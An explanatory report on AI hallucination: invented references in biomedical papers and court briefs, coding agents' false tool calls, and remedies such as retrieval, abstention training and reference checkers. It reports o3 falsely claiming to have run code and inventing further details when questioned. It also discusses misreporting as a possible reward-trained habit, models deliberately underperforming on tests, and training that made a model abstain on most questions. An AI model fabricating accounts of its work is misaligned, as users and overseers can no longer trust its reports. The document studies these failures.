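Some tool results are incomplete in ways a model cannot detect from the results alone. If a database returns half a table with no row count or warning, even a careful and honest agent may add up the rows and report the wrong total. An agent that was better at abstaining would still make this error, because it would have no reason to abstain. To prevent the error, the tool would have to report that rows were missing, or the agent would need another source to compare with.

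## False references and false tool reports in actual use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and tools and read everything the model wrote. In ordinary use, the person using the model can remove an invented reference before anyone else sees it. Records of actual use show how often people fail to do this. These records are good for published papers and court filings but much sparser for the work of agents.

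### Two audits of published references

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published *Fabricated citations*, a short research letter, in The Lancet in May 2026. They audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, all from the open-access part of an archive called PubMed Central. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references. The audit covered the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in an index of medical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

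1. Software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference.
2. Filters removed mismatches with a harmless explanation. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the example of an informally abbreviated title.
3. The software looked for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them had the work, the reference counted as fabricated. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, it counted as a reference error.

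The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The system's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged may be real. Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many invented references the system missed.

The increase can be measured by the share of papers with at least one invented reference or by the number of invented references per 10,000 papers, and the two are easy to confuse.

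| Period | Papers affected | Papers affected, per 10,000 | Invented references, per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The share of papers affected rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The often-quoted twelvefold rise refers to the last column. Affected papers also became slightly worse, averaging about 1.1 invented references each in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026 (the last column divided by the one before it).

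The audit probably misses many invented references because its first step selects only references with a PubMed identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference gets checked only if it carries another paper's identifier or one that leads nowhere. If the doctor published the report and cited the Larsen paper without an identifier, the audit would not check that citation.

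Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched by title instead, so they didn't need identifiers. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. A search of two large catalogues matched 95.1% of the titles. They then used a language model to exclude entries that weren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

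Some of the references that still had no match were real works with garbled titles or in journals that the catalogues don't cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as a baseline, and attributed any excess to language models. If 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025 (made-up figures), the estimate would be 0.4%. They did not judge the references individually, so the method gives a total but can't show whether any particular reference was invented.

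By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which mostly holds papers in the social sciences and law. They estimate at least 146,932 non-existent references across the four archives for all of 2025. Their data stopped in August, so this total assumes the trend continued through December. Almost two thirds of the August estimate comes from PubMed Central, where they sampled only a tenth of recent papers.

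The audits overlap on PubMed Central, but their estimates differ widely. The papers Topaz audited had about 39 checked references each, so 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is about twenty times higher. The identifier requirement probably explains much of the gap, but an excess can also grow for other reasons, such as authors citing more works that the catalogues don't cover. Zhao and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, partly because their title matching was lenient. They also accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so an invented reference that spreads from paper to paper can go uncounted.

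In a third investigation, described in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI used software to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that apparently doesn't exist and 22 cited only genuine works, and they couldn't decide about the other 13. If the proportion in the full sample holds for all 7 million or so publications of 2025, more than 110,000 contain an invented reference. The 22 false alarms show that counts based on software alone can be too high.

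### Near-misses that nobody counts

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned early in 2026 that a paper in a dentistry journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named Nature as the journal, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dentistry paper told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a corrupted citation that came from a language model's suggestion.

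In this case, a model's nearly correct reference was published, and neither audit was designed to count this kind of error. The lenient title search used by Zhao and colleagues would probably have matched it to the preprint, so it would have been counted as real. Under Topaz's procedure, it would at most have been classed as a reference error, which isn't included in the 4,046.

Near-misses are hard to attribute to a model even when someone looks for them, because people make the same mistakes. A wrong year looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. CIDRAP cites earlier reviews in which about a quarter of the references in medical journals contained an error, so an increase of a quarter of a percentage point would be almost impossible to detect. The same increase in references to nonexistent works would be easier to notice, because careful authors should hardly ever cite a work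 that doesn't exist.

In laboratory tests, slightly wrong references can far outnumber invented ones, as they did in ChatGPT-5's orthopaedic references. If authors copied both kinds into their papers in similar proportions, the audits would be recording only a small part of the errors. The proportions may differ, because an author who looks up a slightly wrong reference will often find the real paper and copy its details. Looking up the Larsen paper turns up nothing, so the author can only delete the reference or leave it in unverified.

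Zhao and colleagues think that citing real works for claims they don't make is a more common error and harder to detect. Looking up the work in a catalogue can't reveal it.

### How strongly the rise points to AI

Both audits place the sharpest increase in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release to the months journals take to publish a paper. But Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise around the same time in preprint archives, where papers appear without that wait. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people began to leave references to AI only when assistants could search the web and assemble citations. That would be evidence against expecting search to solve the problem, although the timing alone doesn't show which tools people used.

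The rise is also larger where AI writing is more common. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found a correlation of 0.441 with the rate of invented references across subfields, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Individual papers showed the same pattern. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because authors in a hurry might both use AI to polish an abstract and take less care over references.

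In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. We would expect this pattern if authors took a list of suggested references from a model, most of them real, and didn't check every one. It fits less well with the main cause being paper mills, which are companies that sell fraudulent papers.

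Paper mills seem to be one source of invented references. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared two core authors and contained 15 invented references on unrelated subjects. In another paper, 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented, each tailored to a narrow surgical topic and credited to real urologists. Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap, and Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of any invented reference.

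The names in the references provide a small clue about how models produce them. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in unmatched references were 22% less likely than usual to match a real researcher. When they did match one, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. This could be because familiar names prompt a model to answer, as Karpathy's name did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or because a model reproduces the names it has seen most often. Published papers aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because they don't show what the author asked or which model answered.

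Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained after peer review and editing. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected. Some non-existent works now have their own Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, so a quick search may appear to confirm that they exist. Nobody has traced how many readers or patients such references have misled.

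### Invented cases and misquoted real ones

Courts see both kinds of error, and a judge, unlike an auditor, can order the author to explain. *AI Hallucination Cases* is Charlotin's public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. It had 1,455 entries in May 2026. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, it had 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American.

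Vaquill also counted the American entries that involve lawyers rather than people who represent themselves, and found 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These figures show a growing burden on courts, but they aren't error rates, since nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations escaped notice. Judges have also become more alert. Not every decision imposed a punishment, and only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

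The list has separate labels for fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented law, and recent American rulings make much the same distinction. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit sanctions attorneys for fake citations* (2026), the judges in *Whiting v. City of Athens* listed more than 24 fake citations separately from quotations missing from their sources and cases that didn't support the point. A court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) likewise requires lawyers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

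In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer filed two briefs with the Sixth Circuit that cited only real authorities but included three quotations that appeared in none of them. The judges couldn't find similar wording anywhere else. The main brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after an AI tool made for lawyers, and the lawyer admitted using it. The court reserved the word "hallucinations" for fictitious cases but held that citing real ones did not excuse him.

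Such errors may be displacing invented cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) identified 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to real courts and one to the opposing side's brief. Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes this form, and that entirely fake cases are easier to recognise. This is a judge's impression rather than a measurement, but it resembles Walters and Wilder's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, in which inventions fell but near-misses didn't. Lawyers who check only that a case exists would produce the same shift even if the models' errors hadn't changed.

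Two lawyers in California tried to use the distinction as a defence. Their brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists. They told the court that these were typing errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, or in other words that the inventions were near-misses. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the judges compared the details:

| Cited | Claimed original |
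|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland", volume 28, page 742, 2022 | *Udo v. Garland*, volume 32, page 1198, 2022 |
| "Lay v. Holder", volume 729, page 962, 2013 | *Lai v. Holder*, volume 764, page 1098, 2014 |

A typing error couldn't plausibly turn the entries in one column into those in the other, and the real cases didn't support the brief's claims. The judges concluded that the lawyers had picked the closest real names to hide where the false ones came from. "Eduardo v. Garland" also appeared in another of the firm's briefs with the same volume and page. The ruling doesn't establish whether a model invented the same citation twice or someone copied it from one brief to the other.

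The Ninth Circuit defines hallucination more broadly than the Sixth, to include both fabrications and inaccuracies. It cites a study in which legal research tools, tested in 2024, gave answers containing fabrications or inaccuracies to 17% to 33% of the questions. It considers inaccuracies potentially more dangerous, because a reader can detect them only by studying the cited source, but it punished both in the same way. It also held that the rules apply equally to errors people make without AI. Courts care that someone signed the brief without reading the cases, and whether they were honest about it afterwards.

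Court records can therefore establish that a model wrote a false citation, which the audits of papers rarely can. The records provide much less evidence of how this happened. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and a ruling seldom includes the request the lawyer typed.

### What coding agents wrongly assume

Agents leave better records than chatbots because the software that runs them logs every tool call. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied public logs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The tasks came from a benchmark built on real software projects, so the work was realistic, though it wasn't done for actual users. From 80,036 runs, the researchers kept one successful and one failed run per task where available, leaving 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls.

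The study looked for hallucinated tool use, its term for a call that assumes something false about the agent's environment. Software picked out calls that had produced an error. Two researchers then checked each one against the state of the files at that moment, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls, about 8% of the total, in 1,931 runs.

| What the call wrongly assumed | Share of false calls | Runs affected |
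|---|---|---|
| A file, a folder or the agent's current location | 43.3% | 1,123 |
| A Python module, package or name | 41.9% | 1,017 |
| The format of a tool call or the state of the editor | 14.7% | 225 |
| A software version | 0.04% | 1 |

One agent tried to import "env" from a module that had only "Env". Another asked for "textual.src" when the folder was "src/textual". Both are near-misses, but they fail just as wholly invented names would. Shan and colleagues sorted the calls by the assumption behind them, not by how close they were to being correct, so their figures don't show how many of the 9,595 calls were near-misses.

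At least one false call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs were also nearly twice as long, with about 30 calls each against 16, so they had more chances to include a false call. The rates per call were much closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. A difficult task could also cause both the false calls and the failure, so the comparison doesn't show how often a false call ruined a run.

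Recovery took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens when the agent eventually made the call it had intended. In 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues could follow, the agent never tried the call again and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task.

A false call is a wrong guess about the world, not a false report, and here an error message exposed each one at once. Shan and colleagues relied on those messages, so their method would miss a case like Chethan's factory agent, which made up a station name and got back zero rows and no error. They also did not compare the agents' final claims with their logs. A study that did so, using the same kind of log, would give a much better idea of how often agents misreport their work.

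### Claims to have done the work

The best-known false tool reports come from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April 2025 as a model that reasons at length and can use tools such as Python and web search as it reasons. That month the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of an early version, which it had tested without a tool for running code. The model's output often included false claims that it had run code. When a tester questioned such a claim, the model sometimes produced further fabrications to support it, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

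These tool results were entirely invented, since no tool existed to return anything. However, Transluce searched for such claims deliberately, both by hand and by using other models to steer conversations towards them. Its investigation shows that o3 would persist in these claims, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

In OpenAI's own tests, o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1 when answering questions about people, and therefore made more correct claims as well as more false ones. A model more inclined to make claims might also claim more often to have run a program. This is only an analogy, because the questions tested facts about people rather than the model's account of its own actions.

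Anthropic's 500 prompts that call for a missing tool come closer to measuring false reports. But the tools usually exist in everyday work, so the rates of invention on these prompts don't measure the share of false reports there.

### Mistaken or knowing reports

A model that reports work it didn't do may no longer have an accurate internal record of what happened, or it may have one and make the false claim anyway. The word "lie" fits only the second case, but the report reads the same in both.

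Transluce suggested a possible innocent explanation, which is that o3's reasoning text does not carry over to later turns of a conversation. If a user asks how the model got a number it gave two messages earlier, it may have no record of its working and have to guess. "I ran a short Python script" is a plausible guess, because a human programmer would often have done that.

Some false claims bring the model no obvious advantage, which also counts against deliberate deceit. One user reported that o3 claimed to have needed a weekend to read documents that it had read in 36 seconds. Few people would prefer a slower answer. A model that continues text as a busy human colleague might write it would make such a claim without intending to mislead anyone.

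Halstead and Westover argue that misreporting is a learned habit. Suppose a user asks o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, to factorise a number by a set procedure. If the program that scores answers in training has no access to the reasoning, it can't check whether the model followed the procedure. Claiming to have followed it should then score higher than admitting a shortcut, provided the procedure would have given the same answer. When the answer is wrong, admitting doubt may be penalised less. As this predicts, o3-mini was more likely to misstate its reasoning when a comment in the prompt revealed that the number was prime.

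The experiment is ingenious, but plain text prediction would lead us to expect the same result. Once the prompt includes the fact that the number is prime, the most natural continuation is a tidy account in which every division fails. One could test the two explanations by keeping the prompt the same and varying whether the scoring program has access to the reasoning during training. If false accounts became rarer when it did, that would favour the reward explanation. Even then, the model could have learned to give false accounts without any internal record that they are false.

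Several tests could show whether there is such a record. For the doctor's 312 participants, they would work as follows:

| Test | Points to a mistake | Points to a knowing report |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning text | It treats 312 as the registry's figure | It notes the empty record, then gives 312 |
| Ask afterwards what the registry returned | It repeats 312 | It answers that the record was empty |
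| Apply a probe as it writes "312" | The activations resemble those for true reports | They resemble those for other false reports |
| Strengthen the signal that the probe found | The report stays the same | The model withdraws the number |

The first test is the easiest to apply and to over-interpret. A plain admission in the reasoning text would be strong evidence that the information was available to the model, but its absence would show little, since a model can use information that it never writes down. The second test has the opposite weakness, because the question itself may prompt the model to recheck the record. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model had registered the gap while it was writing.

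Only the last two tests examine the moment of writing. The probes of Yin and colleagues beat chance only moderately, and the methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried on text written from documents barely beat it. Neither result rules out an internal record of falsehood, because the probes may have been too simple or trained on the wrong examples.

A probe can also succeed just by recognising empty records, if the false reports in its training data follow empty records and the true ones follow full records. The remedy is to give the model the same empty record many times, with some randomness, and compare the runs in which it reports the gap with those in which it writes 312. Because the prompt is identical in every run, any difference in the activations just before the answer must come from how the model handled the gap.

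Such a difference would still not reveal the motive. *Why did my model do that* describes the same difficulty with models that deliberately underperform on a test. A model might do so to avoid the consequences of deployment for their own sake, or because it expects the user to care about those consequences and is trying to help. Similarly, a model that registers the empty record and writes 312 anyway might be following a habit of always filling in the field, or it might be trying to give the doctor what it thinks the doctor wants. Varying the request could help separate these explanations. If the number disappeared when the doctor asked the model to report any failed lookups, a fixed habit would be the less likely explanation.

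## Trials of remedies for each kind of error

Some remedies change only the prompt or the activations, for example by adding a corrective sentence, pushing activations along a refusal direction, or suppressing a few neurons. Developers have also tried four more substantial remedies: giving the model documents, training it to abstain, checking its references against a catalogue, and comparing its reports with what its tools returned. Most trials count only one kind of error, so they don't show how the remedy affects the others.

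### Giving the model documents

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the averages before any extra training.

| Model | Documents | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
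| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |

Qwen improved roughly as hoped. Llama also got more questions right, but its wrong answers rose by one percentage point because it abstained only about half as often. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, Llama's wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%, while its right answers rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%. The documents may have led it to wrong answers, or having them may have made it more likely to answer. These totals can't separate the two explanations.

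Both models are far weaker than current assistants, which can run several searches and read the results before answering. ChatGPT-5, which had access to web search in the orthopaedic tests, invented few references but got details wrong in many others.

Specialised search tools for academic papers seem to do better still. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes one way in which they can prevent invented references:

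1. The software retrieves records from an index and gives each one a label, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model drafts an answer and puts a label after each statement.
3. A script checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record. If one doesn't, the model has to draft the answer again.
4. Code replaces the labels with links and full references.

The model never writes the authors, title or year, so it cannot make up the Larsen paper or give a real paper the wrong date.

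Tay checked 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none that were invented. Fourteen of the 100 had minor errors, mostly in the year or the journal, which probably came from the index rather than the model. The test was small and informal. Even if the references were independent, finding no invented ones in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But Tay also cites two 2024 studies that found practically no invented references in the output of similar tools.

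The remaining problem is that a real source may not support the claim. The script confirms that the software retrieved R1 but doesn't compare R1 with the sentence that cites it. The model may attribute a statement from R2 to R1 or overstate what R1 found. The 2024 study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, which the Ninth Circuit cited, is a dated example of how common errors can be even with retrieval.

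In the doctor's report, retrieval could supply the correct dose and replace the Larsen paper with a real one. It could also add a genuine citation but leave the incorrect "40 mg" in place. The registry lookup was already a kind of retrieval, so searching further helps with the number of participants only if another source has it. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy can't reach 100% however good search becomes, because some questions have no available answer. The model has to abstain on those questions.

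### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues trained their models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is above 50%. The confidence penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests gives the same rule if the threshold is 50%.

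If the doctor's assistant has a 35% chance of giving the right dose, a guess scores −0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Under a simpler rule that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, a guess still averages −0.3 but abstaining scores −1, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right.

During training, the model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that question. Suppose the model abstains in one attempt and answers wrongly in another. Under the simpler rule, both attempts receive −1, so the algorithm favours neither over the other. Under the three-value rule, abstaining receives 0 and the wrong answer receives −1, so the algorithm makes abstaining more likely.

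The table shows the effect of each rule when the models had no documents. The last column shows how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it did not answer correctly.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-value rule | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
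| Llama 3.1 8B, three-value rule | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-value rule | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-value rule | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |

Compared with the two-value rule, the three-value rule reduced Llama's right answers by 5.7 points and its wrong answers by 42.8 points. For Qwen, the reductions were 10 and 57.7 points. A doctor would probably accept this tradeoff, but someone playing a quiz would not.

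Training and retrieval also worked well together. With both, Llama got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. With retrieval alone it was wrong more than half the time, and with training alone it got fewer right than with both.

The loss of correct answers can be much larger. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, applied the same three-value rule to Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on Natural Questions. The model abstained on 83% of the questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In Wei's experiment, training reduced the same model's share of correct answers on Natural Questions only from 27.7% to 23.5%. Details of the training presumably explain the difference, so the reward values alone don't determine how cautious a model becomes.

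Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to early training, when the model's attempts at many questions include wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. On those questions, any rule that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer pushes the model towards abstaining, and it may end up declining almost everything. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are the same and the model stops learning.

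Their alternative adapts the reward to what the model seems to know. If at least one attempt at a question is right, the question counts as solvable, and the model loses a point for abstaining or answering wrongly. If no attempt is right, abstaining earns a point. They also begin with a stage that mostly rewards accuracy, to keep the model from learning to abstain too soon.

With this method, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, while its right answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%. But training the same model for accuracy alone produced 56.3% right answers, so learning to abstain reduced right answers by 13.6 points compared with accuracy training. The method carried over well to biomedical questions, where wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose slightly.

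The adaptive rule treats errors despite knowledge differently from errors caused by missing knowledge. It trains the model to answer if at least one of its repeated attempts is right, and to abstain if none is. Lucky guesses cause the same problem here as in tests that repeat a question. If one random guess at a dose is right, the rule penalizes abstaining, even though the model never learned the dose.

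Other reward rules produce a similar trade-off. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave one point for either a right answer or an abstention on short questions. Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A model that always abstained would earn full marks under this rule, so the method relies on training that changes the model's behaviour as little as possible.

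### Guessing as a trained habit

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates the same guess rate for its AA-Omniscience test but calls it a "hallucination rate". In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort.

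Suppose two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a guess rate of 59% and gives 236 wrong answers, while the second has a guess rate of 4%, so it gives only 16 and abstains on the other 384.

Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rate covers only questions that each model failed to answer correctly. Greater ability doesn't seem to lower the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on the company's general index but guessed more often.

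But the four figures can't establish that guessing is a habit these models learned in training. The models differ in more than their training rewards, and they fail on different questions. A model that is bad at judging its own accuracy may guess more often than another model equally willing to take risks. The rate also doesn't count the right answers that a cautious model withholds, so a model that always abstained would score a perfect 0%.

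In Wei's experiment, two versions of Llama started from the same weights but were trained under different reward rules. Changing the rule cut the guess rate from 100% to 30%, while right answers fell by only 5.7 points. Naboulsi's study of references did not include an experiment that changed the reward during training. Wei's results show that the reward does cause guessing on short factual questions, and that developers can reduce it without removing most of the model's knowledge. Applying this to invented references, or to models as large as GPT-6.2 Astra, is still an extrapolation.

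A model can learn to guess less without learning which answers to withhold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

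Zhang and colleagues therefore compared Wei's training, at equal answer rates, with software that left the model unchanged and withheld the answers with the highest semantic entropy. Of the answers withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong with the trained models and 84.6% with the software. Training gave the models practically no advantage in choosing what to withhold, but it made the answers they did give more accurate.

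This suggests training a model only for accuracy and leaving the decision to withhold answers to separate software. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a probe, the error rate among the answers given averaged 1.5 points lower than with Wei's method and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. A developer can also adjust the software's threshold at any time. When models were instead retrained with a different reward for abstaining, between −0.5 and +0.5, the share of questions they answered changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward gives direct control over the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, so the effect probably varies with the models and tasks.

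Neither approach removes confident errors. Llama still answered 20.5% of questions wrongly after Wei's training. In Cheang's earlier experiment, training to refuse worked much less well on wrong answers that came from a strong association in the model, which may explain the remaining errors. A near-miss such as 40 mg could remain for the same reason. These trials all used questions with short answers, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would decline to cite the Larsen paper or report that the registry returned nothing.

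### Checking references against databases

Software can check a reference after the model has written it. Many free and paid services now do this, and according to Tay they work in basically the same way:

1. The program reads each reference and looks for an identifier, such as a DOI.
2. It looks up that identifier in a registry. If there is none, it searches catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title.
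3. It compares the title, first author, year and journal in the record with those in the reference.
4. It reports a match, a match with some wrong details, or a reference that needs a person to look at it.

The Larsen paper would fall into the last group. A real paper cited with the wrong year would usually fall into the second group, where the program can suggest a correction.

False alarms are a serious problem. The checker confidently matched 93 of Tay's 100 references and flagged the other seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. Some lacked a DOI, some appeared in the catalogue under the title of an earlier version, and one had lost a word from its title, so "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen".

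A checker's false flags matter more when few of the references are invented. Suppose a checker catches every invented reference but also flags 7% of real ones. In a list like GPT-4's in 2023, where 18% of references were invented, about three quarters of its flags would be right. In published biomedical papers, where Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references were invented, fewer than 4% of its flags would be right. A publisher that automatically rejected every flagged paper would mostly reject papers with no invented references.

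Further checks like those in Topaz's audit help a great deal. In that audit, 91% of the flags were correct. It is less clear how many invented works such checks miss, because Tay's sample contained none and Topaz and colleagues did not estimate the number missed. Even a strict check can pass a non-existent work that has gained a catalogue entry.

A database lookup can't detect when a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for, because the program only compares bibliographic records. If the doctor's report cited the real trial paper for a dose of 40 mg, every detail of the reference would match. The briefs in *United States v. Farris*, which contained false quotations from real cases, would also have passed. Catching these errors requires comparing the claim with the full text of the source. Tay mentions a tool, SemanticCite, that attempts this and labels each claim as supported,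 partly supported, unsupported or uncertain, but warns that no method of this kind is completely reliable.

Checking may also encourage an error that is harder to spot. A model that revises its references until a checker accepts them could replace the Larsen paper with a real paper on another question, much as the lawyers who cited "Eduardo v. Garland" fell back on the closest real case. The trials described here don't test for this.

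Publishers and archives have begun to impose penalties. Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. In 2026, arXiv warned authors that they could lose the right to submit for a year if there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked text from a language model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's computer science section, gave invented references, leftover comments from the model and placeholder data as examples of such evidence. After the ban, authors must get a paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before they can post it.

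The policy allows authors to use AI and punishes them for failing to check its output. An invented reference is good evidence of that failure, because checking would have revealed it. A wrong year is much weaker evidence, since the error may come from the catalogue. The threat of a ban may therefore reduce invented references but have little effect on near-misses or unsupported claims.

### Rejecting calls to tools that don't exist

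The remaining remedies apply to agents. The simplest one checks each tool call before the harness runs it and rejects the call if the tool isn't on the list, an argument is missing or undeclared, or a value has the wrong type.

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models 60 prompts designed to provoke faulty tool calls. Each model answered each prompt once through an interface that enforces the format of calls and once in free text. These 1,200 attempts produced 322 faulty calls, about half of which had a value of the wrong type, such as "all of it" for an amount of money. Calls to invented tools were rarer, with 34 in free text and three under the enforced format.

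The checker rejected all 322 faulty calls, but only because Iyer defined a faulty call by the same rules that the checker applies. The counts of what the models wrote are more informative. In free text, a model with 675 billion weights made faulty calls as often as one with 8 billion. Under the enforced format, Claude Opus 4.8 made no faulty calls, but it made no call at all in 70% of attempts.

Rejecting a call prevents harm but doesn't complete the task, so it also matters whether the agent recovers. *ToolRLA* (2026) combined a list of valid tools in the prompt, an error message for unknown names, and training examples in which a model corrects itself. Together with further training, these cut invented tool calls from about 8% to under 1%, though the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Shan and colleagues checked calls against the files and modules that existed, not just the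 list of tools. When they warned coding agents about 100 false calls before the calls ran, the agents repaired 95. This kind of check can catch a near-miss such as "env" for "Env", which has the right type and would pass the simpler test.

A tool call can be valid and still be wrong. In a test with scripted calls, Iyer gave tools the arguments of other tools, and 61 of 400 calls passed because the arguments happened to fit. A call for Manchester's weather when the user asked about London's would pass every time. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments with the user's request, which might catch that substitution, but proposes this only as further work.

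Validation also doesn't control what the agent writes afterwards. If the harness rejects a call to a nonexistent registry, the agent can still report 312 participants. Iyer's experiments counted faulty calls, not false reports, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Stopping until the tool has run

Gurram's harness let models write a tool call and a final answer in one go. The obvious remedy for a harness like this is to stop the model as soon as it has written the call, run the tool, and then let the model continue. Harnesses often do this with a stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the software halt generation. In one common format, the model writes an "Action" and the tool's reply follows the word "Observation", so the software stops the model when it writes "Observation".

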